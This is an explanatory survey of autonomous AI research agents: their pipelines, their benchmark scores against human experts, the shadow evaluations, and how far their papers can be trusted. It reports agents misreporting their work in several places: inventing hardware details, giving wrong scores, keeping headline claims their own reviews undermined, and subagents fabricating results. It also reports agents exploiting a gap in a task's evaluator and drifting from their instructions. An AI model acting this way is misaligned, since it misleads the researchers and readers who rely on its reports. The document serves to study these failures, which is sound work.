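# Autonomous AI research agents: how far their papers can be trusted and how their claims can be traced to evidence

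## What is an autonomous research agent, and what does it hand over?

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that carries a research project from reading the literature to a finished paper with little or no human help. It uses a large language model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Ordinary software called a scaffold gives the model tools (a literature search, a machine to run code on), stores what happened in earlier steps and sets the order of the steps. Most of the agents discussed here do research on machine learning or computer systems, where experiments can run entirely on a computer.

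The ambition to automate research is older than language models. In 2009 Adam, one of a line of "robot scientists" built for yeast genetics, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that these robots logged their hypotheses and the provenance of their data (where it came from and what happened to it) in a form that other people could audit. Language-model agents can investigate a far wider range of questions, but few come with such a record.

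### One run, from idea to review

The best-documented agent is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university partners. The first version (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Scientist*) modified a template, a small working program written by people, and each paper cost less than $15 to produce. The second version, AI Scientist-v2 (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), writes its code from scratch. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature in March 2026, covers both versions.

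Yamada and colleagues document one run of the second version in enough detail to follow. The prompt was the theme of a workshop on negative results in machine learning. The model generated research proposals, each with a title, a hypothesis and a list of experiments. While drafting them, it could search Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, to check whether someone had already done the work. One proposal aimed to improve how a neural network handles new combinations of parts it has already learned, by adding a penalty during training. The planned tests included standard language datasets and machine translation.

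Next came the experiments, which the scaffold divides into four stages. The agent first gets a minimal prototype working, then tunes its settings until the results are stable on at least two datasets. It then works through the research plan until the computing budget runs out. Finally, it runs ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributes.

Within each stage the agent does not work in a straight line. It runs a tree search, which goes roughly like this:

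1. The model writes a plan and a Python script for one experiment. Script, plan and results together form a node of the tree.
2. The scaffold runs the script. If it crashes, the node gets the label "buggy" and the error message goes on file.
3. If it works, the agent plots the results, and a second model that can read images inspects the plots. A missing legend or a misleading axis also makes the node buggy.
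4. The scaffold picks several nodes and grows a new one from each, either to repair a buggy node or to improve a working one. A language model decides which working nodes look most promising.
5. When the stage ends, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there.

A tree that Lu and colleagues publish from a different run shows the agent making many small repairs, much as a graduate student would. The run studied how to stop a network from relying on shortcuts. At the root node, the agent built a set of handwritten digits in which color was an easy but unreliable clue. In later nodes it fixed a crash, added two photo datasets and corrected how the data was split. In the final nodes it varied the strength of the method and its warm-up period.

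Some nodes only repeat an experiment with a new random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. The same code with a different seed gives a slightly different result. Running several seeds gives an average and a spread, which a reader can use to judge whether a difference between two methods is more than luck.

The agent combines its results into figures, and a language model writes the paper. To find works to cite, the agent searches Semantic Scholar for up to 20 rounds and records a reason for each citation. The Automated Reviewer, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output), then writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into one verdict. It receives only the paper's PDF, not the code or logs. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

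The finished paper in Yamada and colleagues' run reported that the penalty did not help. It later scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold. The proposal had included a machine translation test, but the paper tested only short, artificial arithmetic expressions.

### The other systems, and how researchers test them

A handful of other agents come up again and again in this literature:

- AutoResearchClaw works through 23 fixed stages. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, added panels of agents that argue over the hypotheses and, later, over the results.
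- DeepScientist is a single agent that runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with separate skills for coding and for writing.
- AI-Researcher divides the work among specialized agents for surveying the literature, coding and writing.
- ScientistOne, also known as the Science One Framework, comes from Google. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, designed it to tie each claim to its evidence during the run.

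General coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can also take on research tasks, though they weren't built specifically for science. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of coding agent and model. Developers are still adding components to research agents. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an agent in which one component criticizes the draft and another runs extra experiments in response.

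These systems are easiest to compare on tasks that come with an evaluator, a fixed program that scores a proposed solution. In Cloudcast, one of the tasks Meng and colleagues use, the agent has to find a cheap way to send data across cloud networks. The evaluator runs the agent's code and returns a cost, so lower scores are better. The human experts' solution scores 626.24, which is the baseline an agent has to match. Because results depend partly on luck, Meng and colleagues ran each of five systems three times on each of five tasks, producing 75 papers.

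An evaluator scores the solution but doesn't check the paper, so an agent can beat the human baseline and still describe its method wrongly. Many research questions also have no evaluator. Of the 100 tasks that Fei and colleagues set, 70 were open-ended, with no score the agent could use to measure its progress. Human experts or an LLM judge have to grade the work on such tasks.

### What the reader receives

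A run produces a folder of files, called artifacts: the paper, code, logs, result files and bibliography. The folder can be large. AI Scientist-v2 stores the script, plan, error messages, running time, measurements and figures of every node, including unsuccessful ones. The coding agents in the test by Fei and colleagues averaged about 92 steps per run.

Most readers see only the paper. This is partly habit, since conferences and journals circulate papers and logs are tedious to read, but often the other material isn't available. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found public code for 20, but public random seeds or execution traces (step-by-step records of what ran) for only 9. They did not test whether the public code still works. Sakana AI watermarks its agent's papers so that people can tell a machine wrote them, but a watermark doesn't show whether the results are right.

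Someone who reads only the paper can catch some of an agent's mistakes but not others. Lu and colleagues examined one paper by the first AI Scientist in detail and found that its main numbers matched the logs exactly. However, the paper listed a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better, an error that an attentive reader can catch. It also named the wrong graphics processors, V100s instead of H100s, which even a careful reader could not detect from the paper alone. The agent could not find out which hardware was used, so it made up the detail.

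The workshop paper had a more serious hidden problem. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data. A network trained on much of the test data can score well by memorizing it, so the reported accuracies may be a poor measure of how well the network handles new data.

Fei and colleagues think this pattern is general, with the evidence against the claim already in the agent's own folder for most of the failures they found. They also compared two LLM judges with human experts on 50 runs. A judge that got only the run's transcript, in a single pass, found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked. A judge that could open all the files and execute code found 80.7%. They attribute the difference to file access. That is probably a large part of the reason, but the better judge also worked through a structured checklist,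 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of file access.

### How an early mistake spreads

In most of these systems, the output of one stage is the input of the next. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, says this design is simple to build and follow, but that its main weakness is that errors spread.

An invented example shows why the result is hard to spot. Suppose an agent wants to improve software that recognizes birdsong. An earlier paper reports that a plain recognizer gets 80% of the recordings right and the best one so far gets 84%. The agent's summary of that paper leaves out the 84%, so the agent aims to beat 80%. It builds a new method, compares it with a plain recognizer and measures 82% for the new method.

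The 82% measurement is correct and matches the log. But the introduction now gives 80% as the best known result, the results table compares 82% with 80%, and the abstract reports a new record. The sections are consistent with each other, yet the method scores two points below the result in the earlier paper, and a reader can find this out only by opening that paper.

Meng and colleagues argue more generally that such a paper looks coherent because the same error runs through all its sections. A built-in reviewer may not help much. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the reviewing agent often works from the same evidence as the writing agent, so it can confirm that the paper is consistent but has no independent way to find the original mistake. In the birdsong case, the reviewer would work from the same faulty summary.

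Rasheed and colleagues describe a case from an outside evaluation of the first AI Scientist. The agent's keyword search did not identify micro-batching as a standard training technique, so the agent reported it as a new contribution. In another run, the plan called for a test under several settings. Later edits to the code left only one of them in effect, but the paper still described the broader test.

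A careful literature stage would not be enough to keep errors out of the final report, because the agent that coordinates the work can introduce them too. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in the final reports of three systems that search sources and write reports, to see which component had introduced them. The coordinating agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in one system, 52.6% in another and all of them in the third. The rest came from subordinate agents, some of which passed on mistakes they had received. These systems run no experiments, so the shares may differ for a full research agent.

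Even when an agent finds a mistake, it may not fix it. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network for predicting the energy load of heating and cooling systems. The neural network had barely learned anything. The agent noticed this and wrote in its own review section that the main finding was "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. Retraining the network would have taken a one-line change, but the scaffold didn't require the agent to act on its review.

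### What "autonomous" covers

The word suggests that people stay out of it. In practice they tend to be present at both ends. Ding and colleagues found at least one point of human entry in 21 of their 24 systems, such as the choice of topic, a code template, a baseline to improve on or approval of single steps. They also separate who carries out the research from who judges whether a result is new and valid. A system can automate the first without the second. (Their own definition of an autonomous research agent is broad and includes systems that handle just one stage.)

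In the workshop experiment, for example, the model proposed about twenty ideas. People then changed the prompt to steer it toward practical fields such as finance and agriculture, and got about twenty more. They chose three of the roughly forty ideas. The agent ran each chosen idea several times with different seeds, writing a complete paper each time, and people picked the best paper for each idea. Nobody edited the code, figures or text.

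The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), an account from one of the partner institutions, calls this selection optional, a way to save effort. Lu and colleagues add that without it the agent would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. This seems right about the content of any one paper, but it doesn't show how good a typical paper is. Yamada and colleagues say they did not measure that, because they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review. One criterion people used in the selection was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors, which a reader with only the PDF cannot check.

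People also work on the scaffold before a run begins. To use AI Scientist-v2 on tasks like Cloudcast, Meng and colleagues had to rewrite the goals of its stages and change its prompts in 14 places, because most of the early runs trained neural networks instead of solving the task. General coding agents may need less of this work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents did all of the engineering, but people repaired the scaffold, supplied passwords and set up the project folder, and later extended a deadline and asked for a more readable version.

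Liu and colleagues' AutoResearchClaw has seven autonomy settings, from no human input to human approval of every stage. Two papers from the same system can therefore involve very different amounts of human judgment, and readers cannot tell how much unless someone discloses the setting.

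## Do agents match human experts when a machine can check the result?

Agents do best relative to human experts on tasks where a machine can check the result. On many of these tasks, they already beat published human solutions. How much this means depends on which human result the agent has to beat and how many attempts it gets.

The 75-paper test by Meng and colleagues offers a detailed set of scores. Its five tasks come from Automated Design of Research Systems (ADRS), a benchmark of real problems in computer systems. Each task has starter code, an evaluator and a score from a human solution:

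- Prism: decide which graphics processors should run which language models.
- Cloudcast: send data across cloud networks cheaply.
- EPLB: balance the load in a model made of many specialized sub-networks, and compute the arrangement quickly.
- LLM-SQL: rearrange a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation when it reads the rows.
- TXN: order database transactions so that the whole batch finishes sooner.

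All five agents used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives each agent's best score from three runs, and scores worse than the human score are in bold. Meng and colleagues obtained the agents' scores by running the submitted code themselves, because the agents' papers often misreported them.

| Task | Better | Human | ScientistOne | AI Scientist-v2 | AutoResearchClaw | AI-Researcher | DeepScientist |
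|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | higher | 21.89 | 26.26 | 26.26 | 26.25 | 26.26 | 26.26 |
| Cloudcast | lower | 626.24 | 618.08 | **627.11** | **690.37** | **734.28** | 620.09 |
| EPLB | higher | 0.1265 | 0.1459 | 0.1270 | 0.1266 | 0.1449 | 0.1284 |
| LLM-SQL | higher | 0.6920 | 0.7222 | 0.7320 | **0.6757** | 0.7148 | 0.7307 |
| TXN | higher | 2724.8 | 3906 | 4184 | 3247 | 4311 | 4286 |

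ScientistOne and DeepScientist both beat the human score on all five tasks. ScientistOne's Cloudcast solution was about 1% cheaper than the human one, and its scores were 4% higher on LLM-SQL, 15% on EPLB, 20% on Prism and 43% on TXN.

These agents did worse than the human experts in four cases in Meng and colleagues' results, although the paper says every system matched or beat the experts on every task. Three of the agents found more expensive Cloudcast solutions than the experts did, and AutoResearchClaw also fell short on LLM-SQL. AI Scientist-v2's Cloudcast solution cost only 0.1% more than the human one, while AI-Researcher's cost 17% more. AutoResearchClaw may be better than its scores suggest, because five of its 15 programs needed helper files that were missing when Meng and colleagues re-ran them. In a later blog post, *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) say only of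 ScientistOne that it matched or beat the experts on every task, and the results support this.

ScientistOne was not the best solver overall. It led on Cloudcast and EPLB but came third of the five agents on LLM-SQL and fourth on TXN. Meng and colleagues also list published scores for AdaEvolve and EvoX, two programs that search for better code without reading the literature or writing a paper. EvoX beat the human score on all five tasks, and AdaEvolve had the highest LLM-SQL score of any system, 0.7520. A system evidently doesn't need to do either of those things to do well on tasks like these.

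ScientistOne's winning Cloudcast program is an example of what the agents produce. Cloud providers charge for data that leaves their networks, so sending data to several destinations along a partly shared route can save money. Finding the cheapest set of shared routes is a classic hard problem called the Steiner tree problem. The program first solves an easier version, in which the data can split into fractions and take several routes at once. It then runs randomized searches for whole routes, favoring the links that carried a lot of data in the easier version. Meng and colleagues inspected the code and consider the algorithm novel, though it builds on standard techniques.

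### The best of three runs against one human solution

Picking the best of three runs raises the average reported score whenever scores vary by chance. If an agent's scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. ScientistOne also selects within each run, where it can send up to 100 candidate programs to the evaluator.

This selection hardly affects the comparison with people on TXN, where ScientistOne's three runs scored between 3636 and 3906, so even the worst was a third above the human score. It matters much more on EPLB, where the best program found in the first run scored 0.1287, less than 2% above the human score, so the 15% lead came from another run.

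Another problem with the EPLB comparison is that the score depends partly on how fast the program runs, which varies with the hardware. Meng and colleagues took the human score from an earlier publication, so some of the difference may be due to different hardware. AutoResearchClaw's lead of 0.0001 on this task is too small to be meaningful.

Best-of-three is a fair measure for someone who just wants a cheaper way to send data, because they can run the agent three times, score the results and use the best one. It is a poor guide to how an agent would do on a problem where nobody can easily tell which result is best.

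AI Scientist-v2 also had help choosing its final program. Normally a language model makes this choice, partly on the quality of the plots, but Meng and colleagues replaced this step with a rule that takes the highest score. The table therefore shows results for the best program the search found, which may not be the one the language model would have chosen.

The human baseline is one published solution. It shows that people can do at least this well, but not how well they could do if they made as many attempts as the agents to maximize the same score. AI-Researcher, DeepScientist, AdaEvolve and EvoX all scored within 1% of 4310 on TXN, almost 60% above the human score. Such similar results from four different systems suggest that improvements were easy to find and the human solution was far from the limit. The human solution on Cloudcast was much harder to improve on. ScientistOne cut the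 cost by only 1.3%, and a search four times as wide cut it by only another 0.01, to 618.07.

The LLM-SQL scores need extra caution because several agents, including ScientistOne in one run, exploited a gap in that task's evaluator. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that even a legitimate win covers only part of systems research, which also requires formulating the problem, studying the workloads and weighing the tradeoffs of deployment.

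### Competitions and leaderboards

MLE-Bench provides a broader human baseline by ranking an agent's score among those of human entrants in 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model. Meng and colleagues ran ScientistOne on five of these competitions. It reached gold-medal level in classifying brain tumors and detecting 3D objects for self-driving cars, and silver on two image-recognition tasks. On the fifth, which involved code notebooks, it finished above the median entrant. DeepScientist, the only other agent they tried, earned one gold and two silvers but scored zero on 3D object detection.

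These medals are not quite equivalent to human ones. The official MLE-Bench rules allow a single submission, but ScientistOne could check its score on the test data up to 16 times and used the scores to choose between models. Meng and colleagues argue that this is closer to a real Kaggle competition, where entrants get feedback from a public leaderboard. That is true, but Kaggle bases the final ranking on data for which entrants received no feedback.

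Three of the five competitions date from 2019 and 2020, so a language model may have learned from solutions that entrants posted online. *ResearchGym* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, raises the same objection to several earlier benchmarks.

Parameter Golf, an OpenAI competition, was still running when ScientistOne took part, so old solutions were less of a concern. Entrants train a small language model in under 10 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, and the result must fit into 16 megabytes. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of a test text, so lower is better. ScientistOne scored 1.0600. The best leaderboard entry on April 27, 2026 had scored 1.0611, and other entrants have since beaten that score.

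ScientistOne led by about 0.1%, and it built on others' work, since it could read the official leaderboard solutions up to the cutoff date. Its own contribution was a better way to compress the trained model. In ablations, most of the gain came from a loop that repeatedly refines the compressed weights. DeepScientist had the same material but didn't change the algorithm, and its entry exceeded the size limit.

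People and agents also share a leaderboard in the nanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Some ideas from the speedrun have proved useful far beyond it, including the Muon optimizer, which has been used to train large models such as Kimi K2. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent contributions by AI agents as of April 2026. But it warns that the agents' training data may have included relevant ideas, and that a leaderboard leaves out everyone's failed attempts.

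Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested newer models on a similar task without internet access, so they couldn't use existing submissions. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the winning solutions all resembled ones in the literature.

### Agents and people on the same clock

The comparison also depends on how much time is allowed. An agent can write and test code much faster than a person, so a short deadline favors the agent, while a longer one gives the person time to understand the problem. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, accounts for this by comparing agents and human experts under time limits. Such comparisons are rare. METR (2026) noted in July that most benchmarks for AI research have no human baseline, or only one at 8 or 40 hours.

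PostTrainBench compares agents with human developers, though not on equal time. Agents get a fixed period to train a raw language model to answer questions well. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, reported in March that the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The raw models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their own developers had trained scored 51.1%. The best agent of September 2025 scored 9.9%, and much stronger models have come out since March, so the gap is probably smaller now.

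*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists experiments in which agents have already beaten human experts at making small models train faster and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In each case the agent had a fixed metric to improve and an automatic check on its progress. METR suspects that agents can find good solutions to many textbook problems but still can't improve the highly optimized methods that leading AI companies use.

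One way to find out would be to ask agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed method they had not seen, and measure what share of the human method's gain they achieve. If the human method raised a model's test score from 50 to 60 and the agent's method raised it from 50 to 52, the agent would have achieved 20% of the gain.

Such a test would probably be harder than ADRS, even though a machine could measure the gain in both, because the agent would have to match an advance that people had just made. On ADRS an agent wins if people left room for improvement, and on some tasks they left a lot.

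### Success rates inside OpenAI

Companies can also measure how agents do on the work their researchers give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures count only tasks the agents finished on their own.

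Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

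No person did the same tasks, so the human baseline is only an estimate of how long someone would have needed. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company arrived at its first set of figures. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. People stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report.

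OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers learn what agents are good at, the success rate can rise without any change in the agents. It could also fall if researchers give better agents harder work.

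These rates look low next to benchmark results. The writer Ramez Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents inside OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. His figure for Google is nine minutes. By early 2026, the best model on METR's benchmark of software tasks had reached the same success rate on tasks that take a person four hours.

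Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade. This is plausible, but the human baseline also differs. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. His OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though both companies' data show a gap in the same direction.

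### Why a checked proof is stronger evidence

AI has most clearly gone beyond human experts in mathematics. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam points to AI-generated proofs and to counterexamples that disprove major conjectures. One of his examples is a proof from OpenAI that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician first states the theorem precisely in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms or from something already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, no matter how convincing it sounds or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

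The Riemann hypothesis illustrates the difference between a proof and a test score. It states that all zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. Computers have checked trillions of these zeros and found every one on the line. Mathematicians have never taken this as a proof, because there are infinitely many zeros and an unchecked one could lie off it. Their caution is reasonable, since the Mertens conjecture, a related claim about whole numbers, had also held in every case anyone had computed when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

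A benchmark score is more like the check of the first trillion zeros. The evaluator's score of 618.08 for ScientistOne's Cloudcast program measures the cost on the networks in the test. It doesn't show whether the program would save money on other networks, whether the benchmark's cost formula matches what companies pay, or how close the program is to the best possible solution. A proof that no solution can cost less than 618 would settle the last question for the test networks, but the benchmark doesn't require one.

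People still have to check that a statement proved in Lean means what mathematicians think it means. If someone defined the zeta function wrongly, so that it had no zeros, the "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it. People also have to check that the proof relies only on accepted axioms. Both checks take far less work than checking the proof itself, especially when the definitions come from a library that many mathematicians already use.

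Easy checking may also help explain why AI became so good at mathematics. Naam argues that formal mathematics suits AI training unusually well because machines can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. He expects superhuman performance in such fields.

Most claims in machine-learning papers cannot be proved this way. Lean can verify that an algorithm always returns a valid route, for example, but not that a new training method will work better on next year's data. Researchers need experiments to test that, and someone has to judge whether they chose the right ones.

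## Do agents match human experts on open research questions?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that human experts do better than agents on open research questions outside mathematics, where a machine can check a proof. Without an evaluator to score the answer, the researcher has to decide which experiments would settle the question and when the results are good enough to publish.

The most direct test is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper. Researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission, a method the team calls shadow evaluation. Because the papers weren't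 public, the agent couldn't have memorized the answers or looked them up online. The graders had also already spent months on the same question.

### Two questions, six days

One question was about personas, a language model's stable patterns of behavior, such as a cheerful or cautious manner. The agent had to find out whether people can measure and control personas by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training.

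The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as patient records. Its accuracy drops without warning when new data differs too much from the examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data changes harmlessly. The alarm also had to use something specific to this type of model.

The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, separate GPU credit and full web access. The original authors helped set these budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches.

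The Personas paper scored 2 ("Reject") on a six-point scale, and the TabPFN paper scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). The highest single rating was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the Personas paper.

The TabPFN paper shows that an expert's grade can measure things a score cannot. The agent proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. On artificially altered data, the alarm beat two established methods, Detectron and D3M, so an evaluator that compared detection scores on this data would have recorded a win over the human baseline.

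Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, was not impressed. The alarm seemed to repeat one earlier method or part of another. Its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real-world changes in the data, where guessing would score 0.5, and the agent had not tested the two competing methods on those changes. The agent had also written its own version of D3M although the original code was public, so the alarm may have outperformed a poor copy.

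Nguyen objected even more strongly to the paper's main conclusion. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no internal signal could. In Nguyen's experience those signals do fail, so the experiments were probably right, but they could not support such a general conclusion. Recognizing this kind of error takes judgment, even when a program can check the number from each experiment.

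Some benchmarks now combine both kinds of test. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on complete physics research projects. An agent passes only if its results pass a fixed program's checks and its work meets every essential requirement on a reviewer's list. The reviewer is an AI agent that can open the code and logs, and human experts audited its grades.

### Where the agents went wrong

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by team members.

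The agents had a poor sense of what publishable research requires. In the Personas run, the agent picked five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, an author of the original Personas paper, warned that this could be circular. A model trained on cheerful text may write "delighted" more often without becoming more cheerful in any other way.

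The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. Each agent could ask for reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF, and from three outside AI tools. These reviews found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked traits. But they listed serious flaws next to minor ones, and the agents treated both much the same. The agents typically added caveats or narrowed their claims when they needed a better experiment. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision and got a "Weak Reject" every time.

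The TabPFN agent also had trouble backtracking. It considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that its original goal was impossible. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not simply report that it had failed.

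The agents used their time and money poorly. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

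Finally, they gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. One agent never used the credit it was given for a paid review. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a more serious case, in which an agent ran its baselines with entirely different settings from those in its plan.

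### What they did well

The agents' engineering was much better. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and people stepped in only for the logistical problems and late requests described earlier. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system folder, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. This surprised the team's collaborators. Before the runs, nine of the 11 who answered a question about likely events expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

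Both original authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The Personas agent also produced a small result that interested Africa. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on their style did not.

Seven of the 11 collaborators had expected the agents to report results selectively or manipulate them in similar ways. But Kirgis and colleagues checked the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean deceiving the reviewer with an attractive but unsupported result. The Personas agent ran a test that gave a rival method the same training budget, and the outcome overturned the agent's own headline claim.

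Subagents did invent or misrepresent results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft. This suggests that checking during the run helped, though with only five cases it is hard to know how reliably it would work elsewhere.

Honest reporting also did not guarantee an accurate description of the method. Nguyen noticed that the TabPFN paper gave one rule for triggering the alarm in the main text and a different one in an appendix, so a reader could not tell from the paper which rule had produced the results.

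### How much can two papers show?

Two papers are a very small sample, and both are about machine learning. Kirgis and colleagues accept this limitation because detailed grading takes experts days. They point out that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two early pilots. The failures are therefore unlikely to be a one-off accident, but all five runs used the same two questions, and the agents might have done better on others.

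The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote in a side note that the agent's work missed the point of the original paper, but left this out of the formal review. The graders coauthored the evaluation, and some of its lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team disclosed all this, included collaborators with other views and published the reviews. But outsiders can fully check only the Personas run, because the original TabPFN paper is not yet public and the team has withheld the agent's paper and logs from that run.

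Bias against AI could have affected the exact grades, but it would not explain the missing comparisons or the unsupported conclusion in the TabPFN paper, which a blind reviewer could also have criticized. The agents' AI reviewers also rejected the papers, but this is weak support, since neither paper was good and these reviewers might have rejected a good one too.

Some of the failures could be due to the scaffold, OpenClaw. A bug in it forced the team to reset the TabPFN agent 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each reset erased part of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor. The TabPFN agent did get the lower grade, but that could easily be chance.

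To test this objection, they gave the TabPFN question to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, the scaffold made for it. The experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake and used up all $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It did improve on the first attempt by finding and using a dataset that had changed in the real world. The team reports no grade from the original authors for this run, so the evidence is weaker than for the first two.

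The team's results are best read as describing the agents of mid-2026, since newer models have come out after these tests. The team could not use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. The team planned follow-ups with several models.

### A society of 936 agents

A much larger experiment ran from August 19 to November 12, 2026, on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints (papers made public before peer review). Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues describe it in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*. The experiment began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35 (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). The laboratories ran 936 agents, which produced 936 studies with code and data.

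People chose the research topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments, and shared results and criticism in chat rooms. Most experiments used small language models that anyone can download, so other agents could check the results by running the code. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and nobody fully verified those reports.

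The researchers matched 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months and had both sets rated without author names. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives these average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigor | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
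| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents also scored higher on clarity, according to Times Higher Education, whereas the experts in the shadow evaluations found the agents' writing almost impenetrable. The raters here were two Gemini models that read only the text. They could not check whether the code did what a paper described, so a paper could get a high score for rigor by describing a rigorous experiment.

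There are other reasons to be cautious about these scores. Maier reports that the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. All 21 setups of text-only AI judges that the researchers tested also failed a basic check involving text with scrambled words.

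AI ratings of novelty may be especially unreliable. *rTaste* (2026) had two models rate whether each of 415 experiments by research agents was distinct from existing work. One model classified 387 as distinct and the other 298. Their agreement score was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Still, agents also did better on correctness than on novelty in other tests. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers gave five agent-written papers average ratings of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Unlike the Gemini judges, they rated clarity even lower.

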